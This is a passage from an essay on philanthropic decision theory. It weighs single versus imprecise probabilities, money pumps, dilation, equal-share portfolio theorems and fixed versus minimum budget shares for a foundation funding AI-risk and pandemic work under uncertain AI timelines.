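The simplest reply is that the planner can look ahead. In a July 2026 forum discussion of Elga's paper, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Michael St Jules points out that accepting the first bet rules out refusing both. Evan LaForge prefers to list the four combinations (one bet, the other, both or neither) and eliminate "neither", because "both" beats it whatever happens.

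Elga (2012) concedes part of this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, where he accepts that a person who uses maxmin and looks ahead escapes the argument. If the funder refuses the late bet, it will refuse the early one too, because the early bet alone could lose $5. If it accepts the late bet, it will accept the early one to lock in the $5. It can foresee all this, so it accepts both.

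A planner can only look ahead if they know which bets are coming, though. LaForge allows that a person who hears about the second bet only after refusing the first may end up with neither, and attributes this to a lack of information. Foundations are often in this position because they don't know what next year's applicants will propose. A single probability wouldn't guarantee the $5 here, but it would still rule out refusing both bets.

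### The same mistake with separate buckets

Separate buckets can miss a sure gain even when everyone has full notice. Suppose a foundation's AI team is considering a grant with the early bet's payoffs and its pandemic team one with the late bet's, where losses represent harm. Each team rejects any grant that would do more harm than good in expectation under some probability in the foundation's range. Both teams therefore turn down their grants, though together the grants would have guaranteed the foundation a gain of 5.

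Teams that each trusted their own forecast would approve both grants, but they could make the opposite mistake and approve two grants that together do harm. Suppose the AI team puts the chance of early AI at 0.7 and the pandemic team puts it at 0.2. Each finds a grant that does 10 units of good if AI comes when the team expects and 15 units of harm if it doesn't. The AI team values its grant at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5. The pandemic team values its own at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 5. Both teams approve, but one grant does good and the other does harm whether AI comes early or late, so the foundation does 5 units of net harm either way.

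A board that added up each pair of grants before deciding would avoid both mistakes, whether it used one probability or a range.

### Plans that people later reject

Dynamic inconsistency means making a plan and later rejecting it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In an example using Ellsberg's urn, a player who uses maxmin holds bet III, whose lowest expected value is about $33. The player pays $1 to swap it for bet IV, whose lowest expected value is about $67. Someone then draws the ball and reveals only whether it is yellow.

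If the ball isn't yellow, bet IV now pays only on black, so its lowest expected value is zero, while bet III's is still about $33. The player therefore pays another $1 to swap back and is $2 worse off than if they had kept bet III. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay $100 and the player has wasted $1.

A player who foresees this can refuse the original swap, but then they keep the bet they like less because they don't trust their later choice. They could also swap once and resolve not to swap back. Gustafsson (2022) argues against such resolutions and defends every axiom of expected utility theory using money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave a person worse off for nothing.

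Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people with Ellsberg's preferences will, under general conditions, give up something they could have kept for free. Unlike many earlier arguments, theirs doesn't assume that rational people expect to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, so it is harder to dismiss.

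This is probably the best recent argument for single probabilities, but it is directed against preferring known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse. It counts more directly against maxmin than against maximality, which requires neither preference. DiGiovanni responds to money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences by saying that the person doesn't strictly prefer the losing trades, so they can decline them.

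### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something can also make a belief less precise, an effect called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a coin puzzle by Roger White, which also works with arrival dates. Someone who knows when AI will come writes the true answer, "early" or "late", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails markings, then toss the coin. It lands with "early" facing up.

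Before looking, the funder thought the probability of heads was exactly 0.5. The coin landed with "early" facing up, so it shows heads if and only if "early" is the true answer. The probability of heads is therefore *p*, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. If "late" had landed facing up, the probability of heads would be 1 − *p*, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The funder therefore knows in advance that looking will replace the exact probability of 0.5 with a range.

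A maxmin funder might even pay not to look. Suppose a bet on this toss wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the funder doesn't look, the bet's expected value is $1. If the funder looks, its lowest expected value is −$5.60 or −$3.40, depending on the word, so the funder refuses the bet. The funder would therefore pay up to $1 not to look. A result by the statistician I. J. Good implies that someone who maximises expected value with a single probability has no such reason to avoid free information.

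Dilation makes more sense if the range represents a committee whose members each have a definite probability for early AI. They all start with 0.5 for heads and disagree once they see the word on the coin, yet none of them has made a mistake. This explains why the range widens, but a maxmin funder would still have a reason to turn down free information, which is a serious drawback for a funder deciding whether to commission forecasts.

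### When evidence does not fix a number

The philosopher James Joyce defends probability ranges by looking at evidence instead of bets. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, whose bias is unknown, has never been tossed. Someone who uses single probabilities will probably give heads 0.5 for both coins. Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (roughly how much of it there is). The evidence about the two coins has the same balance but very different weight. Someone who uses ranges can show this difference by giving heads 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. In a 2005 passage that Elga quotes, Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

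Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how beliefs change. Suppose a person starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If each coin lands heads on its next toss, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the familiar coin and to 0.67 for the other.

This reply captures the weight of evidence fairly well, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin. The width of a range isn't a reliable measure of weight either, because two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other provide a lot of evidence but may leave a wide range.

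Turning ignorance into one number is a harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Chandler that spreading probability evenly over a quantity gives a different result from spreading it evenly over the quantity's inverse. Suppose the funder knows only that AI is between 10 and 40 years away, and counts arrival within 20 years as early. Spreading probability evenly over the years gives early AI a probability of 1/3, so the funder chooses B. But the funder is equally ignorant of the average speed of progress, which must be between a fortieth and a tenth of the remaining distance per year. Spreading probability evenly over the speeds gives early AI a probability of 2/3, so the funder chooses A.

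Elga could accept all this. He claims that a rational person has some exact probability, but leaves open whether two rational people with the same evidence could have different ones. In the 2026 discussion *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Jim Buhler asks why anyone should then act on their own number if another is just as appropriate. Vasco Grilo answers that any body of evidence has one correct probability, which people can only approximate. If Grilo is wrong, the funder's whole budget may depend on a partly arbitrary number.

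### Indeterminate belief and model uncertainty

DiGiovanni argues that adjusting for model uncertainty doesn't capture this kind of ignorance. A funder who weights two forecasting models at 0.4 and 0.6 is unsure which is right but still gets a single probability. Someone with an indeterminate belief has no single probability and doesn't expect to find one by thinking longer.

A little evidence can tip an exactly balanced belief, but it needn't settle an indeterminate one. DiGiovanni returns to the person who can't judge whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, and imagines an open letter supporting a pause growing from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The extra signatures can slightly raise every probability in the person's range and still leave some above one half and some below.

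The researcher Nate Soares objects that every decision is a kind of bet, so people have to turn their uncertainty into a choice when they act. DiGiovanni replies that the choice needn't reveal a belief about which option has better consequences overall. Someone who can't rank two grants by their total effects might choose one because of a moral duty. Someone who gives a number under pressure reveals only which number they would pick if they had to.

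That seems right as a point about belief, but it may not help a funder whose only aim is to reduce existential risk. When comparing total effects doesn't settle which option is best, this funder has no other aim to guide its choice. It could pick arbitrarily or adopt another decision rule, but its indeterminate belief gives it no basis for deciding which to do.

### Forecasting skill and unforeseen outcomes

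Defenders of single probabilities also make a practical argument. Gregory Lewis points out that forecasters' exact answers to hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. He thinks similar judgement should give guesses about which actions help that are better than nothing. Carl Shulman argues that making credences coarser leads to worse predictions and decisions.

DiGiovanni replies that withholding a judgement isn't the same as guessing at random, and that skill at forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to AI's effects on the distant future. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. DiGiovanni also thinks that claims about "better decisions" tend to assume the exact probabilities they are meant to support.

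Lewis's argument is stronger for arrival dates than for the effects of grants. Forecasters get scores for their predictions of AI milestones, though not yet for transformative AI, but nobody gets a score for estimating how much a grant reduced the risk of extinction. So a funder has better reason to use a single number for *p* than for each of the payoffs (10, 3, 2 and 8).

DiGiovanni's argument from unforeseen outcomes applies mostly to those payoffs. A funder can list ways a grant might help or do harm. For example, public tests of AI abilities might warn people of danger, but they might also help companies train more capable models. There may be other effects that nobody has thought of, and they could outweigh everything on the list. The funder can add an entry for "something else" but can't say how likely it is or how good it would be. There is also no particular reason to expect the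 unknown benefits and harms to cancel out.

In everyday life this matters much less, because people understand how familiar actions work and have seen them succeed many times. Richard Yetter Chappell defends expected value even in the harder cases, arguing that people who use it should do better on average across the possible worlds. But calculating that average requires weights for those worlds, and DiGiovanni denies that the evidence provides them.

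The argument remains unsettled. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of it drew 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first place. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, according to *Results*. DiGiovanni and Mogensen had both already defended imprecise beliefs in print, so the judges' reaction is weak evidence of how convincing others would find the essays.

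### What each answer would mean for the budget

If a rational planner must settle on one probability, that probability and the rate at which returns diminish determine the best split. Even with square-root returns, an equal division between A and B is best only if the probability is exactly 5/13.

If a planner may keep a range of probabilities, the funder still needs a rule for acting on it. Maxmin and minimax regret each yield their own split of the budget, while under maximality an even split is permissible but not preferred.

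Suppose the funder nevertheless promises each side half the money for the next five years, and new evidence then narrows the range to 0.4 to 0.7. Every probability in the new range favours A, so maxmin, minimax regret over the range, maximality, and expected value with any single probability from the range would all put the whole budget into A, but the promise would keep half of it in B.

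## Does distrust of the forecasts lead to fixed shares?

Suppose every complaint about AI forecasts is right, and the forecasts are no better than a coin toss at predicting whether AI will come early or late. A funder who follows them puts everything into A or everything into B and picks the better option half the time. If AI comes early, this funder achieves 10 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 6. If AI comes late, the average is 5.5. An even split also achieves 6 if AI comes early and 5.5 if it comes late.

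So with proportional returns, following worthless forecasts does as well on average as dividing the money equally. Forecasts that are right 60 per cent of the time raise the averages to 6.8 and 6. The even split does better only if forecasts are right less than half the time. That could happen, given the broad panels' record, but it is a much stronger claim than that nobody has tested the forecasts properly. Distrust justifies a divided budget only with a further premise, such as that the funder dislikes large losses.

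### A model of cautious planning

The economist Karthik Tadepalli has a simple model in which that premise produces a split. A planner divides money between two causes of uncertain value, and returns are proportional to spending. A Bayesian planner maximises expected value by funding only the cause with the higher average, while a minimax planner, who minimises the largest possible regret, funds both. If neither cause can do harm and either might achieve nothing, the minimax planner funds each in proportion to the most it could achieve.

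With a maximum of 10 for A and 8 for B, A gets 10/18 of the budget, or 56 per cent. If A's maximum is 20, its share rises to 71 per cent. Tadepalli concedes that the planner has to guess these maximums, because realistic distributions have no upper limit. A funder who finds a credence of 0.5 too speculative would have to rely on a guess about the most that AI-risk work could achieve, which seems even harder to defend.

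Tadepalli expected the result to hold for any number of causes, but the proportions don't hold for three. Suppose a third cause could achieve at most 2. Ignoring it risks a regret of 2, while the best split between the first two risks 4.4. The minimax planner therefore gives the third cause nothing, although proportional shares would give it 10 per cent. So the model doesn't support giving a share of the budget to every view that might be right.

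He also ran a simulation with a planner who is averse to risk in the amount of good achieved. In the main version, the planner values good by its logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10. Tadepalli drew 1,000 sets of probability distributions for the two causes, found the best split for each set, and compared it with three simpler rules:

- give everything to the cause with the higher average
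- divide the money in proportion to each cause's 95th percentile, as a stand-in for its maximum
- divide it in proportion to each cause's average

The first rule was most often the closest to the best split, but its misses were large. Shares in proportion to the averages had the lowest mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. The ranking depended on the settings. With much weaker risk aversion, giving everything to one cause had a lower error than the other two rules, and using the 80th percentile instead of the 95th made the second rule much better than the others.

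The running example shows how this can go either way. The table gives A's share for a funder who values good by its logarithm.

| Credence in early AI | Best share for A | Everything to the higher average | In proportion to the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 0% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 100% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Proportional shares are closer to the best split at a credence of 0.5, while the all-or-nothing rule is closer at 0.2 and exactly right at 0.7. The proportional shares also move from 39 to 68 per cent as the credence changes, so they aren't fixed, and anyone who uses them still needs the forecast.

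One commenter accepted the mathematics but asked why an altruist should be risk-averse. A taste for risk would explain why someone buys lottery tickets, but it wouldn't show that they should. The commenter imagined two options. The first has a 60 per cent chance of helping two people and otherwise helps nobody. The second is certain to help one of them, chosen by a fair coin. Each person has a 60 per cent chance of being helped under the first option and a 50 per cent chance under the second. A sufficiently risk-averse planner would pick the second, although both people would prefer the first.

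Tadepalli replied that risk neutrality has absurd consequences too. In the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble whose prize doubles with each successive coin toss has an infinite expected value, so a risk-neutral person should pay any price to play. The commenter pointed out that risk aversion alone doesn't remove the paradox, because it returns if the prizes grow fast enough. Tadepalli said he simply was risk-averse and didn't offer that up for debate. A foundation would need more than that to justify giving up expected reductions in existential risk.

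Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be as cautious as they like with their own prospects but should maximise expected welfare when others bear the consequences. Snowden concludes that a donor should pick one charity in simple cases, but allows that real cases may offer other reasons to split donations.

The split also depends on which total the funder is risk-averse about. The 68 per cent in the table counts only what this funder achieves. Suppose instead that the funder cares about the sum of its own work and other people's, and that other people's work will achieve 10 units whether AI comes early or late. At a credence of 0.5, maximising the expected logarithm now means putting everything into A, because the funder's gains and losses are smaller relative to the total and risk aversion has less effect. Any single foundation is a small part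 of the effort to reduce existential risk, so a funder who is risk-averse about the overall result will often behave much like a risk-neutral one.

### Equal shares under extreme ambiguity

A theorem from finance comes closer to what supporters of fixed shares want. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, consider an investor who has a best guess about how *N* assets will perform but doesn't fully trust it. The investor considers every probability distribution within a distance *κ* of that guess and picks the portfolio with the least bad worst case among them. As *κ* grows, the chosen portfolio approaches equal shares in all *N* assets.

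The proof turns on a simple formula. The worst-case risk of a portfolio is its risk under the best guess plus a penalty, which is *κ* multiplied by a measure of how concentrated the portfolio is. Applied to the funder's expected values of 6.5 and 5, with a share *x* in A, one version of the formula gives a lowest expected value of

5 + 1.5*x* − *κ*√(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

The square root is 1 when all the money is in one option and about 0.71 when the split is even. If the best guess is wrong by *κ*, a funder who holds only A could lose the full *κ*, because the whole error could fall on A. A funder who splits evenly would lose at most 0.71*κ*, however the error is divided between the two options.

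The funder puts everything into A up to a *κ* of 1.5. A's share then falls to 69 per cent at a *κ* of 3 and 55 per cent at 10. The funder can end up near 50:50 without any particular preference for equal shares, because when *κ* is large enough, the difference between 6.5 and 5 is small compared with the penalty for concentration.

Pflug and colleagues tested the result on 151 weeks of returns from seven market indices, covering shares, bonds, property and gold, and found that the best portfolios approached equal shares even faster than their theory required. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive the same limit in a similar setting. So the mathematics seems secure, and the doubt is about whether a funder's problem meets its conditions:

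- The planner must judge each portfolio by its worst case.
- The planner must measure the distance between distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Pflug and colleagues warn that the result need not hold for another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler distance.
- The planner must invest the whole budget.
- Payoffs must have no upper or lower limit.

They add that they don't mean to recommend equal shares in general.

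The case for equal shares depends heavily on the third condition. Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, show that equal shares follow when the investor has to invest at least some minimum amount. An investor who is free to hold money back will invest nothing as ambiguity grows. In the model in *Portfolio diversification and model uncertainty* (2018), an investor with too little confidence in the expected returns also makes no risky investment.

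The funder in the example stops spending when *κ* passes about 8.2. Just below that point, the funder still gives 57 per cent to A. A funder who is allowed to keep the money therefore never reaches an even split, because the doubt that would justify 50:50 is enough to stop all grants.

One answer is to count keeping the money as another option whose value is just as uncertain. Keeping it then gets only one equal share and is no longer the safe choice. *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, an essay that applies the theorem to donations, suggests this approach. It is plausible for a foundation that would spend the money later, since nobody knows how much good later grants will do. But the essay stresses that the donor must be about equally unsure of every option. If one looks fairly reliable, like the date-proof work C, a donor might do better to pick that one.

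The last condition fails in the running example, where A's payoff lies between 3 and 10 and B's between 2 and 8. Hsieh and Gan (2026) prove in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* that when each option has its own limits and any combination of payoffs within those limits is possible, extreme ambiguity leads to putting everything in the option with the best worst case. Here that is A, whose lowest possible payoff is 3, compared with 2 for B. If the two lower limits were equal, every split would be equally good.

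Their assumption doesn't fit the funder's problem exactly either. It allows A and B to do badly together, whereas in the example A does badly only when AI comes late and B only when it comes early. Given this link, a maxmin funder who thinks any probability of early AI is possible gives A 46 per cent. A completely ignorant funder might therefore give A 50, 100 or 46 per cent, depending on which payoffs it thinks possible and how they are connected, and it needs to know both before it can cite the theorem in favour of equal shares.

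### Counting the views

Equal shares also require a list of things to divide the money between. With one bucket for early AI and one for late AI, each gets half. If the foundation then splits "late" into one bucket for the 2040s and one for the next century, each of the three buckets gets a third. A's share drops from 50 to 33 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Splitting "early" into three buckets instead would have raised A's share to 75 per cent.

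Investors can make this mistake with real money. Pflug and colleagues describe experiments in which the economists Benartzi and Thaler asked people to divide pension contributions among the funds on offer. Many split the money evenly whatever the funds were, so people who saw more share funds put more into shares. A later study of American pension plans found that roughly two thirds of investors divided their money evenly, but no statistical evidence of the same error.

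Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, said he split his contributions equally between bonds and shares to minimise his future regret. A fourth-century rabbi advised keeping a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third "ready to hand". Both rules split money equally, but the resulting shares differ because Markowitz counted two categories and the rabbi counted three.

For AI dates, it isn't even clear whether a "view" means a date or a forecast. If the panel, Ord and Kokotajlo each had an equal bucket, the panel's would fund B and the other two would fund A, giving A two thirds of the money. If the foundation added a bucket for Lifland, whose forecasts are now close to Kokotajlo's, A's share would rise to three quarters. Lifland and Kokotajlo share a model, so the fourth bucket would mostly count the same evidence twice.

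The funder can avoid the problem by weighting each view. If late AI has a weight of 0.5, dividing it into two periods with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 leaves the total unchanged. But this works only if the weight of a combined view equals the sum of the weights of its parts. Weights that are never negative, add up to 1 and combine in this way follow the rules of probability, whether or not the funder calls them credences. It would be odd to choose them without asking how likely each view is.

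### Who sets the shares?

A rule that gives equal shares to "credible" views needs a test of credibility. Suppose a view gets a share if the funder thinks it has at least a 10 per cent chance of being right, and two views already qualify. If the funder's estimate for another view rises from 9 to 11 per cent, that view goes from no money to a third of the budget. Fixed shares were supposed to stop small changes in unreliable estimates from moving a lot of money, but the credibility test lets them do so.

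Suppose half the board wants to give A 30 per cent of the budget and the other half wants 70 per cent, and nobody can show which is right. If distrust of a number is a reason to divide money between its possible values, the board should spend half the budget according to each proposal. A would then get 50 per cent, the average of the two. The board would have refused to average two probabilities because neither was reliable, but averaged two budget shares that were no better supported.

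A defender of fixed shares could reply that every method rests on some judgment it doesn't justify, and that a share is at least a decision the board can take responsibility for, whereas a probability is a claim about the world. This reply has some merit, because board members who disagree completely about AI may still agree on a 50:50 split and get on with their work. That makes the shares a sensible compromise between board members, but it doesn't show that they are a good response to the evidence, or that the board should resist changing them when the evidence changes.

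### What a split by date leaves uninsured

Buckets for different dates protect against choosing the wrong date. They protect much less against errors in the payoff estimates, because the money in each bucket still goes to whatever looks best by those estimates.

Suppose the funder wrongly believes that A achieves 9 if AI comes late, when the true figure is 3. The funder compares 9 with B's 8 and chooses A for the late bucket, having already chosen it for the early one. All the money goes to A even though the buckets are separate, and if AI comes late, the funder achieves 3 when 8 was possible. The optimizer's curse also affects the choice within each bucket.

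A funder who guards only against errors in dates is guarding against errors in the better-tested part of the calculation, since nobody scores estimates of what grants achieve. To guard against errors in those estimates too, it could create separate buckets for people who think AI-risk research works and people who think it doesn't, and do the same for pandemic work. With two possible dates, that makes eight combinations of views. The funder would again have to decide how to count them, and people holding some of these combinations would consider none of the options worth funding.

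A direct split between A and B would do better here, because money reserved for B stays there even if someone overestimates A. But that split creates buckets for fields of work, and the argument for it would depend on how reliable the payoff estimates are and how valuable it is to keep both fields going. The arrival date of AI would be only one consideration among several.

### Gains that separate buckets miss

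Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, raises a different objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). If a funder gives each cause the same amount every year, its grants will imply inconsistent values for the same goods. In Sempere's example, one year's grants imply that a unit of one good, green, is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of another, red. The next year, the opportunities to fund green are worse and those to fund red are better, and the grants imply a value that conflicts with that range.

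The loss is easier to see in an example with one bucket for AI and another for pandemics. The table shows how much an extra £1 million would achieve in each year, in separate units for each risk.

| | AI-risk units | Pandemic-risk units |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 2 |
| Second year | 4 | 6 |

If the foundation moves £1 million from pandemics to AI in the first year, it gains 10 units of AI-risk reduction and loses 2 units of pandemic-risk reduction. If it moves the same amount back in the second year, it loses 4 AI units and gains 6 pandemic units. It ends up ahead by 6 AI units and 4 pandemic units for the same total spending. This is an improvement whatever the relative importance of the two risks, so the fixed yearly shares wasted money.

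The foundation's refusal to move the money also can't reflect a consistent judgement of value. In the first year, it treats 2 pandemic units as worth at least 10 AI units, so each is worth at least 5 AI units. In the second, it treats 6 pandemic units as worth at most 4 AI units, so each is worth at most two thirds of an AI unit.

The usual reply is that buckets can trade. The pandemic bucket could lend the AI bucket £1 million in the first year and be repaid in the second, leaving both better off. Sempere accepts that trading can fix the flaw but regards it as a hack. The exchange rate would depend on which side negotiated better or more stubbornly, whereas a single funder could ask itself how much it values each outcome. His objection seems right for AI dates but less so for moral views, where the funder may have no settled exchange rate.

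Trade may also be a smaller departure from fixed shares than it appears. In the example, each bucket spends the same total over the two years. The flaw is in dividing the money afresh every year, and a foundation that fixed the shares for a whole decade and allowed saving and borrowing between years would get the same gain without changing the size of either bucket. But if the best opportunities over the whole decade turned out to be in pandemics, saving and borrowing wouldn't be enough, and the foundation would have to change the shares.

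Trades between buckets with different views on AI's arrival date also need care. According to *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, a trade that everyone welcomes is less clearly good when the parties have different beliefs. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, swapping fruit makes both better off. But suppose the early bucket puts the chance of early AI at 0.7, the late bucket puts it at 0.2, and they bet £1 million on the date. The early bucket expects to gain £400,000 and the late bucket expects to gain £600,000, but the foundation ends up with no more money. A board should welcome trades based on different opportunities but be more suspicious of those based only on different forecasts.

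Finding good trades also requires the kind of estimates that buckets were meant to avoid. Sempere admits that estimates of the relative value of work across causes are still poor, and that those for long-term causes are especially rudimentary. He thinks a large foundation should pay for better ones, which would probably cost less than $10 million. Until it has them, it may not notice many of the gains it is missing.

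### Simple rules in practice

The more persuasive defence of fixed shares is about how organisations behave. With proportional returns, an enthusiastic adviser who persuades the board to raise its credence from 0.38 to 0.39 can redirect the entire budget. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example if people who work on AI spend more time with the board in a year when AI is in the news. A rule of splitting the budget equally gives advisers much less influence over it.

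Stable shares help staff too. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that steady yearly budgets made it easier for its specialists to plan. Steady budgets also spared it from comparing every grant with every option in other fields, which was hard because one specialist held most of the knowledge about a grant. It planned to phase in large budget changes over several years, and thought a funder might need to spend about $20 million a year in some policy fields to attract the best people. A foundation that closed its pandemic programme whenever AI forecasts moved earlier would lose those people and couldn't quickly replace them.

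Some evidence suggests that crude rules can outperform sophisticated ones. Pflug and colleagues cite a comparison by DeMiguel and others in which equal shares beat most of the portfolio methods tested, and no method beat equal shares consistently. The explanation was that errors in estimating the inputs outweighed the gains from the more sophisticated methods. With ten assets, a standard calculation needs ten average returns and 55 variances and covariances, and mistakes in any of them can distort the portfolio.

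Equal shares don't always perform best, however. Hsieh and Gan ran a five-year test on 475 large American stocks and a risk-free asset, from 2021 to 2025. Equal shares, bought once and held, gained 83 per cent. A portfolio re-optimised every month, using only the previous month's returns, gained 518 per cent before trading costs. It was nearly three times as volatile, but its return was still higher relative to its risk. The test probably overstates the optimised portfolio's performance, because they included only stocks with complete records to the end of the period. Even so, it suggests that the success of simple rules depends on the setting.

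It is hard to say which setting is closer to the funder's. The running example has only five inputs (four payoffs and one probability), so there is less to get wrong than in a portfolio of hundreds of stocks. But investors can compare methods using decades of prices, while the funder may never find out what its grants achieved. Nobody has tested whether fixed shares will do better than a joint calculation of existential risk, so a claim either way is itself a forecast.

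A fixed rule can also shift advocates' lobbying to the time when the board sets the shares, or to arguments about what each budget covers. A grant to stop people using AI to design a virus could reasonably come from the AI budget or the pandemic budget, and a team short of money has an incentive to describe it as the other team's responsibility.

### Minimum shares inside one plan

Most of these practical benefits come from guaranteeing each field enough money to keep going, so the foundation doesn't need to fix every field's share to get them. It could set a minimum for each field and use a joint calculation to allocate the rest.

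Suppose the pandemic and nuclear team needs 15 per cent of the budget to keep its experts and contacts. At a credence of 0.5, giving B this minimum and A the rest has an expected value of 6.275. That is 0.225 less than putting everything into A, while an even split loses 0.75. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will lower the credence to 0.2 next year. With a team in place, the foundation could then move everything to B and expect 6.8. Suppose that without the team, B would achieve only half as much. The foundation would then do better to stay with A and expect 4.4. A one-in-ten chance of gaining 2.4 is worth 0.24, slightly more than the 0.225 lost this year.

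The calculation still relies partly on a forecast, because it includes a judgement about the chance of new evidence. But the size of the minimum depends mostly on what a working team costs, which the foundation can find out. It doesn't depend on how many timeline views there are or how credible each one is. Once the team is secure, a further pound for B preserves no additional expertise and has to be weighed against spending on A in the usual way.

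A minimum also changes the budget only when the calculated share falls below it. With the square-root returns used earlier, a funder with a credence of 0.5 already gives B 37 per cent, so a 15 per cent minimum has no effect. A fixed share of 50 per cent would still override the calculation.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan included a minimum of this kind. The organisation wanted about 10 per cent of its money to go to straightforward charity, such as proven health programmes, and intended to top up that share only if its other decisions left it too low. Half of the 10 per cent was a fixed proportion of each year's giving, and the other half could be moved to the years when it would do the most good. Open Philanthropy set the minimum for reasons of character and credibility, and didn't try to derive the figure from its uncertainty about which worldview was right.

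Minimums are open to abuse too. If four teams each persuade the board that they need at least 25 per cent, the whole budget is fixed. A foundation can guard against this by asking each team what it would have to stop doing with less money, and by reviewing the answers on a set date. It can also limit how far any share moves in one year, so that a sudden change in forecasts doesn't wreck a programme. A team that still can't explain what its minimum pays for should have to compete for that money with everyone else.
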